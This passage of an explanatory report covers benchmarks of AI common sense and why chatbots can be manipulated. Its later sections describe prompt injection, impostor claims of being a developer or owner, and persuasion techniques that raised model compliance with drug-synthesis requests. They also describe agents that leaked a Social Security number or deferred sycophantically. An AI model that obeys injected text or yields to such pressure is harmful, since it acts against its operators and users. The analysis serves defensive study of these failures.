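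That conclusion is sound for the cases Wu and colleagues retested, but in those cases the model had already mentioned the problem, so it obviously knew something about it. Cases where a model went ahead without objecting are harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 41.1% of items, and it noticed the problem but complied anyway on 13.2%. Wu and colleagues did not ask the same follow-up questions about the 41.1%, so some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge.

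They also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved the scores of the two models they tried it on. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task infeasible would also improve. A fair test of the instruction would include similar tasks that are feasible, as Li and colleagues did with their pairs.

### BrainBench

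*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests for a wider range of mistakes with 100 questions in 20 categories, each based on a particular type of mistake. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the solution or call the provider.

Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode did best, with 80.3%. GPT-5.4 made fewer of these mistakes than the older GPT-4o, scoring 70.7% compared with 39.7%.

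Models averaged 40% on each of the two hardest categories. One consists of questions like the car wash, where something has to be present. The other consists of questions about what a person can see from a particular place, similar to Davis's question about an astronaut on the far side of the moon. The easiest category was exponential growth, at 95%. Tang suggests that models have seen many classic examples in training, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double in number every day.

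Tang reports both accuracy, the share of all responses that are correct, and consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right on every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3% but a consistency of only 58.0%, so many of its correct answers were to questions it got wrong on other runs. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode had a consistency of 74.0%, close to its accuracy, so it tended to miss the same questions repeatedly.

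Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 responses per model, but the results table lists only 300, which implies three runs. Scores within categories also come in steps of one fifteenth, which fits three runs of five questions. If there were only three runs, the consistency figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, since a model is more likely to be right three times in a row than ten.

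The count also affects the findings about reasoning mode, which improved overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The effect varied by category:

| Category | Change for GPT-5.4 | Change for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding indirect requests and sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Recognizing that an object must be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
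| Interpreting how much a word covers | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Everyday physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang thinks that longer reasoning sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. In April, chorrocks found something similar in DeepSeek R1, which reached the right answer about the car wash in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and settled on walking. But each category had only 15 responses, so a fall of 26.7 points is four more wrong answers, and a fall of 6.7 points is one. The gains on indirect requests are more convincing because both models improved by a similar amount. Confirming the losses would take many more questions.

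Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but acknowledges that there is no formal human baseline. Wunderlich was similarly confident about the car wash question before more than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's sample chose walking. All eight models failed three of Tang's questions on every run. Without answers from people, nobody can tell whether the models share a blind spot or those questions are ambiguous.

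## How models compare with people

The strongest language models of 2026 score about as well as people on SimpleBench, a written test of everyday reasoning on which leading models scored under 50% in 2024. People still do far better on questions about photographs and videos. The strength of both results as evidence depends on the questions and on which people were tested. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and machine reasoning, lists three common faults in reasoning benchmarks: multiple-choice formats, leaked answers and a lack of consistent human baselines.

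### Scoring well without the question

HellaSwag, one of the most widely used tests of common sense, was created because an earlier test, SWAG, became too easy for models. In SWAG, a model read about an everyday scene and chose what would happen next. People got 88% right and the best models at first got less than 60%, but *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that a model called BERT soon exceeded 86%. HellaSwag uses the same format. In one question, a woman is chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and the best ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

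*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's creators made the new questions harder. Each question has four possible endings. The right one comes from a video description or a WikiHow article, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. The creators then filtered for wrong endings that a language model rated as plausible but that made no sense to people. They wanted a test on which people would score about 95% and the best models of the time under 50%.

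The wrong endings were a weakness of the test. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the set that researchers normally use, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. Gemini agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The wrong endings contained spelling or grammar mistakes in 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for the right endings. In 85.1% of questions, a wrong ending contained something absurd in itself, such as advice to fit a car with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats, which a reader can reject without knowing the question.

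Chizhov and colleagues tested whether models were doing this by deleting the question and leaving only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the question with meaningless filler text had a similar effect.

The 68% of choices that stayed the same include wrong ones, and some of the right ones may have been easy either way, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of the test is worthless. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 tested got about 84% right with the question and 62% without it. The question helped, but guessing would score 25%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from the endings alone. The result also depends on how researchers run the test. When OLMo 2 was given all four endings together and had to name one, it made the same choice without the question only half the time.

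Length was another clue. Software usually scores each ending by the average probability that the model gives to its tokens. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text comes before them, so longer endings get higher averages. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, chose correctly 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise.

Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on three other tests, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. PIQA has questions about everyday actions and objects, Global PIQA is a corrected version in many languages, and Winogrande has pronoun questions like the Winograd schemas.

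| Test | Random guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA, English questions | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Only Winogrande came down to guessing, because its answers are single words that give no clues on their own. The PIQA scores are harder to interpret. If one answer describes a sensible way to handle a tool and the other a ridiculous one, choosing between them may take some everyday knowledge, even when the tool's purpose isn't given. But the test is supposed to set a much harder task, which is to find what fits a particular situation.

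### Leaked answers

A model may also have seen the questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason for their HellaSwag results. A model that had memorized the answers would make the same right choices without the question, but these models also repeated many of their wrong choices. The experiment covered only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Chizhov and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret.

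Developers can also improve a score without leaking test questions, by training their models on similar ones. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares this to cramming for an exam. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, adds that progress on a benchmark may come from better prompts or the benchmark's structure rather than better reasoning in general.

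HellaSwag is unusual mainly because researchers have examined it so closely. Ernest Davis surveyed more than 100 commonsense benchmarks in 2023 and found quality problems in many of them, according to Chizhov and colleagues. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of common sense unless someone has checked what a model scores without the questions.

### Low scores that exaggerate the gap

Some tests, such as SaliTrap, are weighted towards questions that models failed. In the extreme case, a model that answered 950 out of 1,000 everyday questions correctly would score close to zero on a test built from the other 50.

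Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a new test of 544 elementary questions in text and images. The test measures whether a model gets simple things right every time, including when the wording changes slightly. One question asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Google says leading models have improved significantly over six months, but it is also running a competition for everyday questions that models still get wrong. If Google adds the winning questions to the test, scores will fall even though no model has become worse. Google could avoid this confusion by reporting scores on the old and new questions separately.

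Bad questions can also hide how good a model is. In the HellaSwag audit, 8.0% of questions had more than one right answer, and in 1.1% a different ending was better than the official one. A perfect reader would lose about 5 points by guessing between two good endings in the first group and choosing the better ending in the second. A model that scores 95% could therefore already be as good as the test can measure.

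A human baseline would expose many of these faults, but such baselines can measure quite different things. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles from the series that Latapie cites, has a listed human score of 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solved at least part of it. That is much easier than one person solving every task. If everyone had a 60% chance on each task, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least two people out of nine solved a given task. A model that scored 80% would then fall well below the listed baseline despite doing much better than every person who took the test.

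### SimpleBench

SimpleBench compares models with people who have no special training. Philip, the creator of the AI Explained channel, claimed in *Simple Bench*, an early description of the test, that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models scored under 50%. He kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers.

The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Some require an understanding of space, time or social cues, and others are trick questions. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. Unlike Tang's consistency figures, this average does not show whether a model misses the same questions every time.

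The test's instructions tell models to think step by step and to choose "the most realistic answer". Users rarely give such hints when they ask about an errand, so a high score does not show that a model uses its common sense without them.

Scores have risen quickly since 2024:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
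| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

Random guessing would score about 17%, so GPT-4o did hardly better than chance. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is worse than chance and suggests that the wrong options misled it.

The score for Claude Fable 5.1 is the least certain in the table. It comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page where a browser company copied the leaderboard on 8 September and marked the figures unverified because it could not recheck them. The page also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's own website still said that people outscored every model and that Claude Fable was the best model, at 81.9%. But that introduction has been out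 of date before. A year earlier, it used o1-preview's 41.7% as its example of a model scoring below people, directly above a leaderboard that listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Claude Fable's 81.9%, from June, is better supported because Doroshenko, who tracks changes at the top of leaderboards, recorded the same score, 2.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The human score is imprecise, so whether a model has passed it matters less than it seems. According to Tabbit, each of the nine participants answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, barely more than one per question. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the true average for people like these could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both score within that range. The participants were also native English speakers with at least high-school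 mathematics, so they do not represent adults in general.

With so few answers, nobody can tell which questions people find hard. If nine people had answered every question, SimpleBench's team could have removed the questions on which those people disagreed and checked whether models miss the same questions as people. Even this small sample is enough to show that the gap has shrunk. In 2024 the best model in the table scored 42 points below people, and by June 2026 the difference was less than 2.

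### Pictures and video

The gap is much larger on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test by Scale Labs and the startup Elorian. It has 288 questions about still images and 234 about video clips (*Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал*, 2026). The questions cover things people usually judge at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones, what someone intends to do, or who in a room has unspoken authority.

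People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. The median model scored 30.9%. GPT-6 Astra almost exactly matched the nine people on SimpleBench, if Tabbit's figure is right, but here it scored nearly 40 points below people.

Scale Labs examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to missed visual cues and 5% to reasoning. Letting models write more before answering did not help, and sometimes made them less accurate. This suggests that most failures on the test are not caused by a lack of everyday knowledge.

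Failures of vision and failures of common sense are hard to separate, though. A model that misjudges the width of a parking space has a problem with vision. But a model that can't tell who is in charge in a picture may have seen that everyone is looking at the woman by the window and failed to recognize that this mattered. Dreyfus thought common sense consisted largely of noticing what matters. Describing the picture in words and asking again would help distinguish the two problems, as long as the description also included plenty of irrelevant details.

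### Common sense as agreement

Each question in these tests has an official answer, which the designers usually choose on the assumption that any sensible person would agree. But the car wash poll showed that designers can be wrong about what people will say, so it makes sense to ask people first and use their answers as the standard.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measures the "commonsensicality" of statements and of individual people, then gives language models scores comparable with people's.

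A simple score of this kind can combine two things. One is agreement, the share of statements on which a person has the same opinion as the majority. The other is awareness, the share on which the person correctly predicts what the majority thinks. Awareness matters because people leave things unsaid only when they expect others to supply them. Someone who agrees with everybody but doesn't know it will explain too much, and will miss what others leave out. The geometric mean combines the two:

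score = √(agreement × awareness)

Here are three imaginary people who each judge ten statements:

| Person | Agrees with the majority | Predicts the majority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.90 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67 |
| Carla | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 |

Ben knows the conventional view but often rejects it, while Carla holds conventional views but thinks other people don't. A high score requires both agreeing with other people and knowing what they believe, and someone who completely lacked either would score zero.

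A statement can also be scored, using 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of people who agree with it. The score is 0 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 when it is unanimous. The answer "drive" to the car wash question, which 71.5% of people gave, would score 0.43. By this measure, the question that models have gotten wrong is only moderately a matter of common sense, at least for people who answer quickly.

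Under this approach, a model with common sense should score about as well as a typical person, rather than the 100% that is perfect on an ordinary benchmark, because hardly anyone agrees with the majority about everything. To see whether ordinary benchmarks measure the same thing, Nguyen and colleagues compare models' commonsensicality with their size, their results on a conventional commonsense benchmark, and their ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

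Agreement with people is a poor standard when the majority is wrong. If 60% of people had told the user to walk, a model that recommended driving would have lost points, even though walking would have left the car dirty. For errands like this, whether the advice works matters more than how many people agree with it. Agreement is more useful where shared expectations make an answer right, such as how long a guest should stay or whether a joke is rude.

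What a model's agreement means is also unclear. A person can know what most people think and disagree, as Ben does. A model may have no opinion of its own, so when it answers a survey it may only be predicting what people would say. Such predictions could be good enough for an operator, because a chatbot has to anticipate what customers expect whether or not it shares their views. They would not satisfy someone who, like Vico, thinks of common sense as something members of a community share.

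### Whose agreement counts

The majority view depends on who is surveyed. Suppose researchers ask whether guests should take their shoes off at the door, and 90% of people in one country say yes but only 10% in another do. If the survey includes 800 people from the first country and 200 from the second, 74% of the sample says yes, and a model that agrees appears to have common sense. With 500 people from each country, the sample is evenly split and the statement no longer counts as common sense, even though nobody has changed their opinion. In both cases, nine out of ten people in the second country would disagree with the model.

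Nguyen and colleagues include an alternative calculation in which models' answers also count toward the majority vote. Many models learn from similar text, so if they tend to give the same answers, adding enough of them to a small survey could move the majority toward those answers. A test of whether models share people's common sense should therefore normally count only people's votes.

Nguyen and colleagues also use models to simulate groups of people, which they call silicon samples, and compare the statements that real and simulated groups treat as common sense. The comparison tests for a weakness that a single score can't detect, because a model could match the majority on every statement and still be bad at predicting where people disagree. Such a model would be likely to treat a local custom as if everyone followed it.

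Cultural differences affect some kinds of common sense more than others. A car has to be at the car wash to be washed in every country, but people in one place might judge who has authority in a room by age, and people in another by who talks most. A human baseline of 93.1% shows that the people who took the test mostly agreed with its answers, but a group from somewhere else might agree just as strongly on different ones. Even practical knowledge varies, since people cook with different tools and clean different kinds of floor. Global PIQA is meant to account for this by covering more than 100 languages and cultures.

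The most useful comparison for an operator is between its chatbot and the people the chatbot serves. A hotel chain with guests from both of the imaginary countries would gain nothing from knowing that 74% of people in a pooled sample take their shoes off. Its chatbot would do better to ask where the guest is going, although it would get no credit for asking on a survey that accepts only yes or no.

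## Why missing common sense could make a chatbot easy to manipulate

Suppose a stranger asks a shop clerk for the money in the till. The clerk will refuse, and will probably still refuse if the stranger claims to be from head office. Clerks know what their job involves and what is normal in a shop, so an odd request stands out. They also doubt claims they can't check. If they are still unsure, they can keep the till closed and call the manager.

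Operators now give chatbots jobs such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. The car wash results suggest that models often know the relevant facts but fail to use them when a question's wording points to a different answer. Someone who wants an undeserved refund could exploit this by wording the request so that the model overlooks the facts that should rule it out. That would be manipulation, which means using words to get a system to act against the interests of its operator or user.

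The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan use a similar example in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum. A customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of human defence. Instinct makes people careful about actions that could go badly wrong or can't be undone. Life in a group teaches them whom to trust. Employers add procedures, such as approvals and rules about when to involve a manager. People also have what they call an interruption reflex, which makes people stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. Brachman and Levesque similarly think that common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts a routine.

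Schneier and Raghavan think that language models lack most of these defences. If asked whether a fast-food worker should hand over the takings, a model will correctly say no, but it may not recognize when it is in the worker's position. Training also encourages models to answer instead of admitting ignorance, to please the user, and to handle typical cases well, although security depends on unusual cases. They conclude that models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a third-grader. The essay gives no measurements for this comparison, and experiments on persuasion only partly support it.

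### How much a claim is worth

Doubting a claim does not mean ignoring it. Suppose someone phones a shop and says that she is the manager. In this invented example, 1 caller in 1,000 really is a manager. Managers say so half the time, and 1% of other callers falsely say the same. Out of 100,000 calls:

- 100 come from managers, and 50 of them say so.
- 99,900 come from other people, and 999 of them claim to be managers.

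Only 50 of the 1,049 claims are true, or about 5%. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(manager | claim) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

A caller's claim to be a manager makes it nearly 48 times more likely that they are one, but the claim is still false about 95% of the time. A clerk who thinks that hardly anyone would lie about this is right about callers in general, but most of those who claim to be managers are lying.

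Further evidence helps much only if an impostor would struggle to produce it. Suppose the clerk asks a question about the shop that 95% of managers and half of impostors can answer. A correct answer raises the chance that the caller is a manager only to about 9%. The clerk would learn much more by calling back on the manager's own number. If 95% of managers would pick up, and only 1 impostor in 1,000 could arrange to answer that phone, someone picking up raises the chance to about 98%.

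The figures also depend on what the shop does, because if clerks start paying people who claim to be managers, more people will make the claim. Once 10% of ordinary callers make it, only about 0.5% of claims are true. Clerks know, without working any of this out, that a real manager can come to the shop and that waiting does little harm.

### Four explanations of why a chatbot complies

Imagine a shop's chatbot that may refund up to £50. A user falsely claims to be the manager and asks for £500, and the chatbot pays. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

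| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It also gives the wrong answer about what a clerk should do in this situation | Describe the situation from outside and ask |
| The model has the knowledge but does not apply it | It answers that question correctly but still pays when it is doing the job | Add a reminder that contains no new facts, such as to consider who might be writing |
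| Training taught the model to defer | It pays more often when the user is insistent, flattering or upset | Keep the request and the facts the same, and change only the social pressure |
| The model cannot verify identity, or cannot reliably separate instructions from other text | It treats a manager and an impostor alike if they send the same message | Have the login system report who the user is, in a form the user cannot fake |

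More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but each calls for a different fix. A developer could add knowledge or change what training rewards. An operator could add a reminder to the system prompt or connect the chatbot to the shop's login system. Each test should include real managers, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everyone would pass. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with tests that contain only questions like the car wash question.

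Failing to know or apply everyday facts clearly shows a lack of common sense. Giving in to pressure is a less clear case, because a clerk who knowingly breaks a rule when a customer shouts may lack courage instead. A clerk can also fail to recognize the voice of a manager she has never met without lacking common sense, but she needs common sense to decide what to do when she can't tell who is calling.

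Schneier and Raghavan divide the blame similarly. They say that overconfidence and eagerness to please come from choices developers make in training, and that the missing interruption reflex is an engineering deficiency. They think resisting hidden instructions will require fundamental advances in AI science, and they say nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models.

They point out that a chatbot will say the worker should keep the money, which counts against the first explanation, at least for obvious cases. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that fits the second. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own files. One agent treated a Social Security number as sensitive only when the request mentioned it. The agent refused to reveal the number when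 someone asked for it, but sent it when the same person asked for the whole email thread that contained it.

The study collected examples and did not measure how often such failures occur. Shapira and colleagues note that a single counterexample can be enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

### Deference

Deference, which researchers often call sycophancy, is a trained tendency to agree or comply with the user. If the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer agreeable ones, the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

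Shapira and colleagues suspect that this kind of training explains one of their cases. An agent had published researchers' names without their consent, and a researcher kept telling it that its amends were not enough. The agent offered more each time, from removing the names to deleting its memory of them, and finally agreed to leave the server. A person might also feel guilty about publishing the names, but most people would eventually decide they had done enough.

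However, a model can also change its answer for good reasons. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for treating every change of answer as capitulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was right to change its answer when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Researchers can tell the difference by objecting to both right and wrong answers. A model that abandons 60% of both is probably deferring, while one that abandons 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones is mostly responding to good reasons.

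### Persuasion experiments on GPT-4o mini and its successors

The psychologist Robert Cialdini identified seven principles that people use to persuade each other. He and other researchers, led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested them on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025, *Call Me A Jerk*). They asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, both of which it was supposed to refuse. For each principle, they compared a request that used it with a similar one that did not. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

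That model is now old. A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all in reasoning mode, using only requests about making regulated drugs or an ingredient for them. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the message invoked | GPT-4o mini, insults | Three newer models, drugs |
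|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request that the model had just granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Effort the user had made to help | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Other people or models doing the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
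| Unity | A family bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The requests changed along with the models, so the smaller effects in the last column aren't enough to conclude that newer models resist persuasion better. The wording of each message also affected the results, so Meincke and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of the principles.

The insult request is a poor test of common sense, because a mild insult is harmless when the user asks for it and says it won't cause offence. A sensible adult would probably agree to give one. In those conversations, persuasion arguably moved GPT-4o mini toward the more sensible response.

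The drug requests are a better test, but Meincke and colleagues chose six substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, which left room for persuasion to make a difference. The 35.3% figure is therefore not the rate at which these models normally help people make drugs. With these substances, compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

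Some individual comparisons showed much larger differences than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when the person asking in the story was a stranger and 66% of the time when she was the user's sister, even though the relationship doesn't make the instructions any safer.

Both versions of the request were for the same steroid, so missing knowledge of chemistry or drug law cannot explain the difference. Deference could explain it, and so could a story about family distracting the model from applying what it knows about drugs. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified the tactic, for example by noting that the user was trying to flatter them. If they comply about as often when they identify a tactic as when they miss it, failure to notice is not the main problem,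 and deference is the better explanation.

Meincke and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to know, that persuasion works because models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and treat family leniently, and raters then reward polite, cooperative answers. They call the resulting behaviour "parahuman". If they are right, these models are persuadable partly because they imitate people well, which is a different fault from lacking what people know.

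### A technique that backfires on some models

Models do not respond in the same way to every persuasion technique used on people. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested one in which a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later reviews of many experiments found a small effect.

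Jordan used 60 requests for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which one of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger version asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan compared how often nine models granted the smaller request when it came first and when it followed the larger one. These are five of the nine:

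| Model | Smaller request alone | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four of Anthropic's five models. It backfired on the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, and on the leading models from OpenAI and Google. The two smaller models from those companies showed no clear change. Persuasion had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in Meincke and colleagues' study, so a model can be susceptible to one technique and become more resistant after another.

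Jordan also checked whether any earlier exchange would have the same effect. Starting with an innocent factual question lowered compliance on all nine models. Having the model first refuse a large request on an unrelated subject did less to raise compliance than having it refuse a related one, so it mattered that the user backed down from the original request.

A general lack of common sense does not explain this pattern well. If it did, the technique should have worked best on the weakest models, but the results varied more with developer and model family than with ability. This suggests that training shapes how a model reacts to having just refused a request. The requests were also mild, so granting one was not necessarily a mistake. When Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that models had refused on public benchmarks, many of them for usable instructions, no model became significantly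 more compliant.

### Ordinary users' methods

None of these persuasion techniques requires technical skill. In autumn 2023, Penn State tested what untrained people could do by holding a contest for students and staff to write prompts that made AI systems give biased answers. Fifty-two people submitted 75 prompts. According to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, their intuitive questions worked as well as experts' technical strategies, such as strings of characters computed by an algorithm.

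In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues reran 66 of the prompts on nine models from 2023 and 2024, and reproduced biased results with 53. They also interviewed nine contestants and identified seven strategies for eliciting bias, some of which involved manipulating the model by giving it a role to play, feeding it false information or claiming a scholarly purpose. One contestant who claimed a scholarly purpose said the model "buys that argument".

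The evidence shows that ordinary users can get biased answers, but there is weaker evidence that they do so as well as experts. Guo and colleagues compared the kinds of strategy each group uses, but they reran only the contest prompts. They also used a generous standard for reproducing a result, since one biased answer from any of the nine models was enough for a prompt that asked for free text.

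Many of the prompts involved no manipulation. One contestant just asked for ten love stories and received none about a gay couple. The model was not tricked, so we can learn little about its gullibility from this result. The claims about research are more relevant, because a clerk would want proof of them.

### Claims that a chatbot cannot check

A chatbot usually has even less evidence of a person's identity than a clerk does, since it has no face or voice to recognize. It can still sensibly say that it does not know who is writing. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested whether five assistants would keep to that position.

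All five chatbots refused to accept a user's unsupported claim to be one of their developers. The user then invited them to test the claim by asking questions. Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama asked questions, judged the answers good and accepted the user as a developer. Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers from public information and general engineering knowledge.

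This is the same mistake as trusting a caller because they can answer a question about the shop. An impostor can prepare, so correct answers barely change the odds that the caller is genuine. The three models recognized at first that they could not verify the claim, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but stopped applying it. Their inability to check identity does not fully explain why they gave in, because Claude and ChatGPT could not check it either and did not give in.

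Accepting the claim did not appear to give the user any new access. Qwen and Mistral replied that nothing had changed, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets such as passwords for connected services. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weak because Abbas and Xu asked them whether their permissions had changed instead of trying to use new ones. The study was also small, and a different conversation might have produced a different result.

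Better information helps, but only if the model uses it well. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, an agent caught someone impersonating its owner when it could see the account's ID, but accepted the impostor in a new channel. In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe this. They checked by messaging the owner's usual account, and were told it was still him. This was no evidence against a takeover, because an impostor who controlled the account would have said the same.

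### Instructions hidden in other text

Even a chatbot that is suspicious of its users can be manipulated through the text it reads. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three hotels, and one hotel's website contains a hidden sentence telling any AI that reads it to recommend that hotel. The assistant recommends the hotel, and the user never sees the instruction.

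Schneier and Raghavan use the term more broadly, to include cases where users type such instructions themselves. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack. They call it indirect when the instructions are in content the model retrieves, and consider this form far more insidious.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. If a customer types a command into the name field of a well-built order form, the program stores it as a name. A language model has no such barrier, because it receives web pages and the operator's rules as one long text. Shapira and colleagues call instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable" to these systems and conclude that prompt injection is not a bug developers can simply fix.

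That wording is too strong if it means that models can never tell the two apart. Developers can train models to use the markers that show where each part of the text came from. In one of Shapira and colleagues' own tests, agents recognized an injected message as a policy violation. But recognizing such messages most of the time gives much weaker protection than a barrier that always blocks them.

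People also receive instructions and other information through the same eyes and ears. A clerk who finds a note in a returned coat saying to give the bearer £500 will not obey it, because a note found in a coat has no authority. A model with that much common sense would ignore many hidden instructions, including the hotel's. It might still obey a convincing forgery of a message from its operator. Limits outside the model protect against both. For example, a payment system that caps refunds at £50 will block a £500 refund even if someone tricks the chatbot into attempting it.

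### People fall for cons too

Con artists fool people with ordinary common sense, so a chatbot that falls for a trick does not necessarily lack it. Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s and claimed to be a police officer. Over long calls, he persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Other swindlers have set up fake businesses or spent a long time befriending people online before asking for money.

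The victim of a good con may be reasoning sensibly from false information. For example, someone who sees a busy office with staff and customers can reasonably conclude that the business is real. Being fooled shows a lack of common sense only if a sensible person with the same information would have acted differently. By that standard, the restaurant managers made a serious mistake, because they should have refused such a request by phone even from a real police officer. An assistant that acts on a perfect forgery of its operator's instructions, however, may have made no mistake of judgement.

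The comparison also weakens the claim that models fall for tricks that no child would. Flattery raised the newer models' compliance with drug requests by 7 percentage points, and time pressure raised it by 9. Cialdini developed his principles by studying people, who also respond to flattery and deadlines. To find out whether models are more gullible than people, researchers would have to give both the same job, rules and callers.

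A chatbot would be easier to exploit than an equally gullible clerk, because many chatbots start each conversation with no memory of the last. A clerk would remember a stranger who kept asking for the money in the till, and would call the police. If a trick works on a chatbot only 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

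## Deployed systems that were talked into bad decisions

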